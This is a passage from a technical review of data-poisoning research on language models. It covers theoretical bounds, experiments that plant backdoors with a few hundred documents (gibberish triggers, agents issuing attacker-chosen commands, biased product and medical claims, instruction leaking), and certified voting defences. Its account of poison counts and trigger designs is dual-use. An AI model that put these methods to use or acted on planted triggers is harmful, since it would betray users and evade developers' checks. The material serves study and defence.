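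The threshold returns if the developer sets the model to always give its most likely answer. In the 45% case, the 101 documents would then switch the model from always right to always wrong. So whether background error strengthens an attack can depend on how people use the model as well as what it has learned.

The VC dimension d of a large language model is probably far too high for the formulas to be useful. With 250 planted documents in a billion, dη exceeds 1 once d is more than four million, and a model with billions of parameters can very likely memorise more unrelated facts than that. The theory then allows any amount of damage, although that doesn't mean the damage will occur.

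The theorems also average over random targets, so they are weak evidence that the rare or evenly disputed facts an informed attacker would pick are safe. They are too pessimistic in other respects, because a web poisoner can't see the whole training set or replace documents at will.

The coin proofs treat facts as independent, but facts in a real corpus are connected. A model trained on many documents about how two drugs act might assign a low probability to a claim that they are safe together, even if most of the documents on that exact question make it. That would make the model harder to poison than a simple count of those documents suggests.

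Finally, learners designed to resist poisoning achieve the best rates, and developers don't train language models that way. Gao and colleagues tested four ordinary kinds of model, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to neural networks, and found that the more accurate ones were sometimes easier to poison. They suggest that models which memorise their training data may be more vulnerable. Two standard techniques for discouraging memorisation, dropout and a penalty on large weights, didn't help.

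## Training experiments with random error and with targeted poison

Researchers could test directly whether ordinary error makes poison more effective by planting the same poison in several corpora that differ only in their error rates. No one seems to have published such a test. Existing experiments separately measure how much bad text lowers a model's general quality and how much planted text it takes to produce a chosen behaviour.

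### Bad text and general quality

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on C4 and mixed in varying amounts of corrupted text. They compared each model with a clean twin that had the same architecture, training schedule and number of training tokens. Their measure was perplexity on clean text that neither model had seen, where a higher number means worse predictions. They defined the damage Δ as

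Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

so a Δ of 0.02 means that perplexity is 2% higher.

In one set of runs the corrupted text was random characters, and in another it was a French translation of English documents. In both, the damage approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cε^a,

where ε is the share of corrupted tokens. The exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and C drifted during training. In the random-character runs, both were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training budget.

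The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by cleaning the data. Suppose filtering cuts the corrupted share from 1% to 0.1%. If a is 1, the damage falls to a tenth of what it was, and if a is 2, it falls to a hundredth.

These corrupted documents are only a rough stand-in for ordinary error. Each was a short dialogue in which the same marker came before the bad text, so a model could learn to predict nonsense only after the marker. A badly scanned page has no such marker, which might make real garbling more harmful. But most real errors are much milder than a string of random characters.

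### Why the damage does not follow a square law

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Take a model with one adjustable parameter θ, and suppose its loss on clean data is lowest at θ = 0 and rises on either side as ½hθ², where h measures how steeply the curve bends. Adding a small share ε of poison tilts the curve by εgθ, where g is the strength of the poison's pull. The lowest point moves to θ = −εg/h, and the loss on clean data rises by

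ε²g² / 2h.

The parameter moves in proportion to ε, but the curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so a small move does very little harm. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters if the loss is smooth enough and the clean model sits at a proper minimum. Stopping training before the model reaches the minimum adds a term proportional to ε, but this doesn't produce a fractional exponent.

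Their explanation is that some of what a model learns comes from rare examples that each carry a lot of information. Statisticians call such data heavy-tailed. Imagine a learner that caps the influence of any one example at a level τ. A low cap throws away information from the rare examples, and the resulting error shrinks like τ^(−β) as the cap rises. A high cap gives poison more influence, which grows like ετ^γ. The two errors balance when both are proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and since the loss depends on the square of the error, the exponent is

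a = 2β / (β + γ).

For example, a is 4/3 when β = 2 and γ = 1. If rare examples carried almost no information, β would be very large and the exponent would return to 2.

Nobody sets such a cap when training a language model, but Halder and colleagues argue that training time has a similar effect. Training quickly settles the parameter combinations that strongly affect the loss but takes longer to settle those that affect it weakly. A longer run therefore learns more from rare examples but also gives poison more time to shift the weak combinations. Measurements on one 168-million-parameter model were consistent with the heavy tail their argument requires. Applying the theory to real language models still depends on assumptions that nobody has established.

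They also solved a simplified model exactly and found that the exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter. It also depends on q, which describes the tail. A lower q means that extreme examples are more common. With plenty of data, the many clean examples for each parameter dilute the few bad ones, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. With little data, a single bad example can overwhelm the few clean ones that affect the same parameter, and the exponent is q/(q + 2). If q is 3, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth reduces the damage to about a twentieth when data is plentiful, but only to a quarter when it is scarce. Well-covered and obscure subjects differ in much the same way, although the simplified model does not represent subjects.

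All of this concerns average quality, which is a poor guide to how easy a model is to attack on one subject.

### Triggers that clean text lacks

Most pretraining experiments with targeted poison use a rare string as the trigger. In the largest of them, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to test whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus and ran every combination three times.

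The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A twentyfold drop in the poisoned share of the data therefore made almost no difference. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

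The researchers also tested a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them in total when many appeared in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. This may be because the model needs a certain number of separate updates toward the planted behaviour.

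In another test, the researchers poisoned Pythia about a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through, and almost at the end. With the learning rate held constant, four fully poisoned batches were enough each time, so training first on four times as much clean text did not visibly protect the model. Similarly, in fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in harmless examples barely changed the success of a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests.

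An earlier experiment is consistent with a threshold of this size. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked when 0.001% of tokens (1 million) were poisoned, but not when 0.0001% (100,000) were. The threshold found by Souly and colleagues, between about 170,000 and 420,000 tokens, falls between these two amounts. The two studies used different poison and measured success at different stages of training, so their agreement is encouraging but not a replication.

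These experiments show that adding more ordinary web text, with whatever errors it contains, doesn't protect against this kind of attack. None of them tests whether background error strengthens poison, because the clean text never contains the trigger.

### A harder behaviour and a different count

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closest to a failed extension of the 250-document result. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers used two triggers, a rare string and ordinary text (file paths containing a certain company's name).

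They gave each agent about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and sampled 32 answers to every prompt. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contains the attacker's command. They reason that an agent in real use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But this measure gives much higher figures than counting individual answers. If an agent issued the command in 2% of its answers, independently each time, the attack would count as a success on 48% of prompts.

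The table gives both measures for the finished agents when 0.1% of pretraining tokens were poisoned. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, any of 32 answers | Ordinary text, single answers | Rare string, any of 32 answers | Rare string, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
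| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Larger models were more vulnerable by either measure, although results varied widely between runs. For the middle size and the ordinary-text trigger, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the main measure. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so neither the rate nor the count of poison can explain the difference between sizes.

With the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the first design, which was written as ordinary prose, succeeded on 92.7% of prompts. A second design, which imitated chat transcripts, succeeded on only 3.2% at the same poisoning rate. A filter that looks for chat formatting would therefore miss the more effective design.

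The researchers also tried smaller amounts. The backdoor failed in all five runs with 250 planted documents, which covered all three model sizes. This doesn't clearly contradict Souly and colleagues, because the planted documents were much shorter. The reported rates imply about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text. The behaviour was also more complex and had to survive several later stages of training.

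Ten times as many documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the earlier study. Trained on that many, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. The smallest model almost never issued it with either trigger. The researchers tested the middle model at this count only with the ordinary-text trigger, and it almost never issued the command.

Planting the same number of documents didn't produce the same success rate across models in these runs. With the rare string and 50,000 planted documents, the main measure was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poison rate fell steadily with model size, from 0.07% to 0.01%, so it doesn't explain the pattern either. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the difference. For now, the claim that poisoning takes a near-constant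 number of documents is well supported for simple backdoors measured during pretraining, but untested or doubtful for most other behaviours.

### What later training removes

Further training before release can weaken a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone and found that the language-switching backdoor slowly faded. The speed depended on how the poison had been spread across batches, but they could not find a rule because they had only three arrangements to compare. They also report that their pretraining attacks no longer worked after they fine-tuned the models into assistants, although they did not test a realistic version of that process.

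Zhang and colleagues found more persistence. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for each of four attacks, then trained the models on sample conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect:

- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts.
- A backdoor that made models repeat their confidential instructions leaked more text than a handwritten attack on clean models did, except at the smallest size.
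- Planted claims about products and facts continued to bias the models' answers.

The fourth was a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests. It failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because of later training.

In the agent experiments, fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command for 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning, probably because it first had to learn the format in which agents receive requests. Two further training stages barely changed this rate. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate how often the trigger works.

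The evidence on model size also conflicts. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that among 23 language models tested, larger ones were more vulnerable to poisoning, which agrees with the agent results. But Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase in vulnerability with size only for the backdoor that leaks instructions.

### Claims that compete with ordinary text

Poison that promotes a claim is a better test of cover, because a normal corpus already contains text about the subject. Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for one product in each of 50 product comparisons and a wrong answer in each of 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. The poison had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked. They counted an attack as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to one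 favouring the alternative. In both groups, poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, even though the web presumably contains correct information on such facts as the lengths of most major rivers.

Graf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three pairs of rival companies and five model sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They put the poison directly into the corpus, so the results don't reflect the crawling and filtering that would stop most planted comments. They measured how often each model preferred the attacker's company on 20 held-out pairs of answers. When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, this rate shifted by about 19 to 21 percentage points in pretrained models of every size.

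The researchers report their results by poisoning rate, but the results can also be arranged by count. Each corpus had about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 709-million-parameter model trained on about eleven times as much text as the 65-million-parameter model. The table shows how many percentage points each model shifted toward the attacker's company for similar amounts of poison.

| Poisoned tokens | 65 million parameters, 2.6 billion training tokens | 709 million parameters, 28 billion training tokens |
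|---|---|---|
| about 26,000 | 3.0 | not tested |
| about 270,000 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| about 2.7 million | 18.6 | 17.6 |
| about 28 million | not tested | 20.7 |

The same amount of poison had about the same effect in both corpora. This is surprising if competing text matters, because the larger corpus should contain about eleven times as much ordinary writing about the companies. If a model simply adopted whichever claim appeared in the most documents, an attacker would need proportionally more planted documents to overturn a clear lead.

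One explanation is that the clean models had no strong preference between the two companies. They preferred the attacker's company 52–55% of the time, and learning theory suggests that a small influence has the most effect near an even split. Another is that few web pages compare the two companies directly, so there was little other text to counteract the planted text. The larger model may also have learned more from each poisoned example, which would offset the dilution. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

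Fine-tuning removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model still favoured the attacker's company by 7.4 points more than a matching model trained without poison, but the largest did so by only 2.6. Poison written without dialogue markers shifted the largest pretrained model by 18.2 points, and none of that shift remained after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had found that planted beliefs persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different data and methods for the later training, which may explain the disagreement.

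False medical claims also compete with accurate text in the training data. Alber and colleagues reported in 2025, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. The researchers also tested a defence that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Because this defence checks answers instead of training documents, it doesn't depend on how well the planted text was hidden among ordinary mistakes, but it does need a database that covers the claim.

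### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the background error rate while keeping the targeted poison the same. Souly et al. varied the amount of ordinary text but not its accuracy. Halder et al. varied the amount of corrupted text but reported only its effect on general quality. Zhang et al. and Graf et al. came closest by choosing subjects that clean text covers, but they didn't measure what the clean text contained about those subjects.

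In a suitable experiment, researchers would choose a subject with a known number of documents and make 0%, 10%, 25% or 45% of them wrong. They would plant the same false claim in each version and train a model on it. They would need one set of corpora in which the existing errors agree with the planted claim and another in which the errors are scattered. The computation would be manageable, since the largest model Graf and colleagues trained took about nine hours on four servers.

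The outcome isn't obvious because errors that agree with the planted claim would make poison more effective against a majority vote but slightly less effective against a model that reproduces the proportions in its data.

### When clean data strengthens poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) varied the text around a fixed amount of poison, though it used clean text instead of errors and fine-tuning instead of pretraining. In some cases, the poison did almost nothing by itself but produced a strong backdoor when combined with clean data. Researchers usually expect clean data to weaken poison or make no difference.

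The main experiment began with a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, instructed to answer only in German. This "teacher" wrote 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a teacher's habits from apparently unrelated output if both started as copies of the same model. Every request in this poisoned set contained the same person's name, which served as the trigger.

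A second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the poisoned lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for requests containing a different name or no name. The resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger name and never when it didn't.

The extra training time doesn't explain this, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still never answered in German. Training on twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4.0% German answers. In a training set with a fixed size of 30,000, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were.

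The effect also appeared when the poison was 600 examples giving outdated names for birds, rather than hidden signals in lists of numbers. Earlier research had shown that such examples can make a model write as if it lived in the 19th century. Trained on the poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B did this in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the trigger name. Adding 20,000 clean examples of modern bird names raised the rate to 71.9%.

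A third experiment used examples of a model cheating on tasks, together with instructions that asked only for a passing grade. After fine-tuning on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given those instructions. The rate rose to 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean. With ordinary instructions, the rate stayed close to that of the model before fine-tuning.

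The same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a small white patch and the wrong label "7". When the patch was added to other digits, which had never been poisoned, the classifier classified them as 7 9.8% of the time. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. Adding the same number of correctly labelled pictures of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

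As that comparison suggests, the clean data has to resemble the poison. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers eliminated the backdoor. In the cheating experiment, three of four common datasets raised the rate of harmful answers much less than closely matched examples did, and the fourth, a set of maths problems, didn't raise it at all.

### A regression model of the effect

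Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a method that fits data while keeping every coefficient small. In the German experiment, let x be how strongly the model associates German with lists of numbers, and y how strongly it associates German with the trigger name. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training chooses x and y to minimise

n_p(1 − x − y)² + n_c x² + ax² + cy².

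The first term covers the poisoned examples, which contain both the list and the name, so any x and y that add up to 1 fit them perfectly. The second covers the clean examples, which contain a list but no German influence, so they push x toward zero. The last two terms penalize changes to the original model. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because a list of numbers is more prominent than a single name and the model can respond to it with a smaller change.

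With only poisoned examples, the cheapest solution is to blame the lists. The model then has no reason to answer in German in an ordinary conversation, which contains no list. Clean examples rule out this explanation and leave the name as the only one that fits. An ordinary prompt with the name in it depends only on y, and solving for y gives

y = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + qn_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for a perfect match. The table shows y for 5,000 poisoned examples, using the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500.

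| Clean examples | Perfect match (q = 1) | Weak match (q = 0.1) | Unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 9% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% | 3% |

The number of poisoned examples still limits the attack. y can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data there is. That limit is 77% here and would be 6% with 100 poisoned examples. In the German experiment, the model likewise needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the habit when they were mixed with 100,000 clean ones.

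A small extension of the formula shows what background error might do. Suppose a share p of the otherwise clean examples also push the model toward German, although they don't contain the name. With a great deal of such data, x settles at p instead of zero, and y falls to

(1 − p) / (1 + c/n_p).

An error rate of 1% would therefore make the backdoor about 1% weaker, because the model would attribute a little of the German to the lists. Errors unrelated to German would leave the backdoor unchanged. In this simple model, then, the attacker benefits from accurate text rather than from ordinary error.

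### How far the dilution result extends

The regression model implies that poison alone can never produce a strong backdoor, but Gemma 3 4B, another open model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. The regression model also ignores the training algorithm, yet Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with a simpler algorithm than the usual one.

Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two fairly small models, and nearly all of them relied on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters. The researchers didn't test pretraining. They also built the poison so that the trigger and the task always appeared together, which meant the model could link the poisoned behavior to the wrong one. Many backdoors don't need help separating the two. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the data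 already included one harmful request with a refusal for every harmful request with the trigger, which provided the contrast needed to separate them.

The finding matters most to developers who test a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone. In the German experiment, that test would have found nothing wrong with the 5,000 lists. Mixing the suspicious data with clean examples of the same kind would be a better test.

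It is much less clear that a larger web corpus would strengthen poison in the same way. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data began to weaken the backdoor once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. If 250 documents in a billion were planted, nearly every batch would contain none of the planted ones.

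## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that a particular answer would have been the same if any k documents in the training data had been different, whatever they contained. If k is 250, the proof covers 250 garbled scans, 250 copies of a popular myth or 250 pages an attacker wrote to look ordinary. The defence therefore doesn't have to tell planted text from ordinary mistakes, and an attacker gains no advantage by making poison resemble them.

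The developer doesn't need a clean corpus for the guarantee to apply. Suppose a corpus contains 250 planted documents, and the developer obtains a certificate that the model's answer would stay the same under any 250 changes to the corpus. Deleting the planted documents is one of the changes covered, so the answer must match the one that the clean corpus would have produced. That answer may still be false, because the model can repeat a mistake that most of the honest documents on the subject share.

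An answer certified to withstand 250 changes to the training data also can't depend on any 250 unpoisoned documents, a drawback shared by any rule that discounts rare patterns.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The best-known certified defence comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each document, a number that depends only on the document's own content, and use it to assign the document to one of S groups, called shards.
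2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Put each question to all S models and return the most common answer.

Adding or deleting one document alters one shard, and so at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The winner is therefore safe from k changes if it leads by at least

2k + 1 votes.

A lead of exactly 2k is enough if the rule for breaking ties favours the winner. The number of changes an answer's certificate covers depends on the size of its lead, and some answers get no certificate. Since the lead can't exceed S, no certificate can cover more than about S/2 changes.

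The method also protects against backdoors. The developer can count the votes on any prompt a user sends, including one that contains the trigger, so nobody has to know what the trigger is.

The proof requires deterministic training, so Levine and Feizi sort each shard and fix the random seeds. An edit counts as two changes, because it removes one document and adds another that may land in a different shard. An attacker who inserted comments into 250 existing pages would therefore make 500 changes, and the winning answer would need a lead of 1,001 votes for the guarantee to hold.

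The theorem also requires each change to affect only one shard, which isn't guaranteed for web text. Deduplication compares documents across the whole corpus, so a planted copy of a page could cause the software to delete the original from another shard. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the theorem to changes that affect several shards, but the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the number of shards each change can affect. If every change could affect two, a lead of 501 votes would protect against 125 changes instead of 250.

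Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The table's last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
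| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more shards raises the maximum amount of poisoning the guarantee can cover, but leaves each model with less training data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 shards to 250 weakened the guarantee because the models disagreed more.

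MNIST is easy enough for the vote to make up for very weak models. With 3,000 shards, each model was trained on about 20 images and was right only 49.5% of the time, yet the vote was right 93.4% of the time. Presumably the models' mistakes were spread over many wrong digits, so the right digit usually still got the most votes.

### The cost of certifying against 250 documents

Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. A vote among models trained on separate shards can certify an answer against that many poisoned documents only if the answer leads by at least 501 votes. This requires at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, all of them must agree. Dividing the study's largest corpus, 260 billion tokens, into 501 shards leaves about 520 million tokens for each model.

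Benign error raises the number of shards. If a share p of the models vote for the runner-up and the rest for the winner, the developer needs at least

(2k + 1) / (1 − 2p)

shards. If the wrong votes scatter so thinly that no wrong answer gets a noticeable number, (2k + 1) / (1 − p) shards are enough.

| Share of wrong votes | Shards if the wrong votes agree | Tokens for each of those shards | Shards if the wrong votes scatter |
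|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 501 | 519 million | 501 |
| 10% | 627 | 415 million | 557 |
| 30% | 1,253 | 208 million | 716 |
| 45% | 5,010 | 52 million | 911 |

The factor 1/(1 − 2p) also appears in a simple majority vote among documents. A shared misconception that helps the attacker in that vote also increases the resources this defence needs.

These are shares of votes, which can differ a lot from the share of documents that are wrong. If every shard holds hundreds of documents on a subject and 10% of them are wrong, nearly every model could still learn the right answer. If every shard holds only one document on the subject, about 10% of the models will learn the wrong answer. The table is also optimistic, because adding shards to make up for disagreement gives each model less data, which causes more disagreement.

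Training all 501 models would take roughly 1/500 of the computation needed to train the single model on the full corpus, because each token would pass through a far smaller model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used, 0.52 billion tokens suit a model with about 26 million parameters. The 501 models together would have about 13 billion parameters, as many as the single model.

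The main drawback is lower quality. The smallest model in those experiments had 600 million parameters, about 23 times as many as each of the 501 models would have. Although voting can cancel out mistakes that differ from model to model, it can't supply a skill that all of them lack.

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measured this loss on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. They made the models narrower as the number of shards grew, which cut total training time from 5.3 hours for one model to 2.9 hours for 16. But accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with 16, and 16 shards can certify a prediction against at most eight changes.

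One suggested rule of thumb for the number of shards a dataset can support is the dataset's size divided by the number of examples a model needs to reach the target accuracy. A developer can estimate this with little compute by training a few models on small samples. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues is right, no other kind of defence can do much better than a vote among the most data-efficient models, so the main way to improve the guarantee would be to develop models that need less data.

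### Why rare knowledge suffers most

The obscure drug in the running example appears in 400 documents. The hash distributes them unevenly, so only about 276 of the 501 shards would receive any. If all 400 documents were correct, each model trained on any of them output the answer in its documents, and the other models' answers were unrelated guesses, the correct answer would lead by about 276 votes. That lead would be enough to certify the answer against 137 changes.

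In the example, however, 150 of the 400 documents make the same mistake. If each model follows the majority of its own documents, about 156 models vote for the right answer and 84 for the wrong one. That lead of 72 certifies 35 changes, far fewer than the 250 documents the attacker planted. Benign error cuts the guarantee to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

If documents are assigned at random to 501 shards, a fact must appear in about 3,400 of them, on average, before every shard contains it.

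The ImageNet experiment gave a similar result, although it compared easy and hard tasks instead of common and rare subjects. When Wang and Feizi allowed 100 guesses for each picture, which requires only a rough idea of what it shows, splitting the training data into 16 shards reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 83.2%. With a single guess, accuracy fell by almost two thirds. In a language model's training data, grammar and well-known facts would occur in every shard, so the model would probably retain them, but it would lose much of its information about villages, minor drugs and obscure software.

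The answer could still have a large certificate if the models could work it out from text about related drugs, because it wouldn't depend on the 400 documents.

### Attacks larger than the certificate

The proof assumes that changing one document is enough to control a model's vote. It usually takes more than one, so voting can stop attacks too large for any certificate to cover.

Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor in ImageNet by adding a black square to some pictures and changing their labels. With 32 poisoned pictures and a large square, the attack worked on 70.3% of test pictures against a single model and 22.5% when the training data was split into 16 shards. With 1,281 poisoned pictures and a one-pixel square, splitting the data reduced the attack's success rate from 67.4% to 0.35%.

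They attribute this to an effect they call poisoning overfitting, in which an attack becomes less effective when the training set shrinks and the poison rate stays the same. Dividing the data leaves the average poison rate per shard unchanged but reduces the number of poisoned examples in each. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If 250 planted documents fell at random into 501 shards, they would reach only about 197 shards, most of which would receive just one. A hash with randomly chosen weights, like the one Wang and Feizi used, makes it hard for an attacker to target particular shards.

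The benefit almost disappears once every shard holds enough poison. With the large square and 384 poisoned pictures, the attack worked 98.3% of the time against one model and 97.3% against 16.

### Stronger guarantees from the same data

Deep Partition Aggregation uses each document to train one model. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, use each document to train d of Sd models, so every model is still trained on 1/S of the data. A changed document now reaches d models, but the attacker gains nothing from any that already vote for the runner-up. Accounting for those cases raised the share of test images with a certificate by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. The method requires training d times as many models.

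An alternative is to draw each model's training data at random. Its guarantees hold only with high probability and have been weaker in practice. On CIFAR-10 with ten planted pictures, random selection certified fewer than 40% of test pictures, compared with more than 46% for Deep Partition Aggregation.

Wang and Feizi also describe a version that trains each model on data from a different period. It protects against attacks that start too late or end too soon to reach most of the models. This version could suit web text, since crawls already come with dates.

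Looking inside the models can make the guarantee much stronger. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. They then find the fewest label changes that would alter the overall result. On CIFAR-10, ten shards certified a median of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 shards certified 173. On MNIST, 12 shards certified 356 and 1,200 certified 82.

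If this carried over to language models, developers could use a few large shards and keep much of the rare knowledge. For now it covers only attackers who change labels but not inputs, whereas a web poisoner writes the whole document. The exact calculation also applies to an idealised network of infinite width, which real networks match only approximately.

### Certificates for generated text

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes one token at a time, and changing one token can change everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two guarantees for this case. An output is stable against k changes if no attack of that size could alter any of its tokens. It is valid if no attack of that size could make the model produce a particular harmful output, even if the wording could change in other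 ways.

Stability is often more than a user needs. If poisoning changed the first word of some cleaning advice from "Rinse" to "Wipe", the advice would no longer be stable, but no harm would follow.

For stability, the ordinary vote certificate works on each token. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which works out the attacker's cheapest route to a harmful token:

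1. Count the models' votes for each possible next token, including the harmful one.
2. Move votes from the leading token to the harmful one until the leader is level with the token in second place.
3. Move votes from both of these until they are level with the third, and continue down the list in the same way.
4. Stop when the harmful token has more votes than any other. The number of votes moved is the smallest number of changes that could produce it.

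Suppose that 50 of 100 models vote for "Rinse", 40 for "Wipe" and 10 for "Mix", which would begin a dangerous instruction. "Rinse" leads "Wipe" by ten votes, so the output is stable against only four changes. To make "Mix" win, the attacker has to switch 24 votes to it, 17 from "Rinse" and seven from "Wipe", which leaves 33, 33 and 34. The output is therefore valid against 23 changes.

The certificate for a longer passage is the smallest of its tokens' certificates. All the models must vote on each token before any of them generates the next, which is slow. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but models that agree on the content may phrase it differently and split the vote. A certificate can therefore be weak even when the training data contain no errors.

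In the largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about one billion parameters, to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a particular wrong tool. That is nearly the maximum possible with 500 shards, so the models must have been close to unanimous on at least half of the requests.

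Running all 500 models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. With enough processors to run them all at once, the time would fall to about 0.3 seconds. Retraining only the last three layers of each model made the system up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

They also tested training on human preferences, a later stage that teaches a model which of two answers people like better. They used 20 shards and three models of one to four billion parameters. The table shows the share of prompts for which the first token had each guarantee.

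| Model | Stable against 1 change | Stable against 9 | Valid against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 95% | 46% | 55% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86% | 10% | 26% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 92% | 23% | 39% |

A run-off between the leading tokens raised stability to 42–62% against nine changes. But the guarantee covered little text after the first token. With the simple vote, on average about six tokens were stable against one change, and at most half a token against nine.

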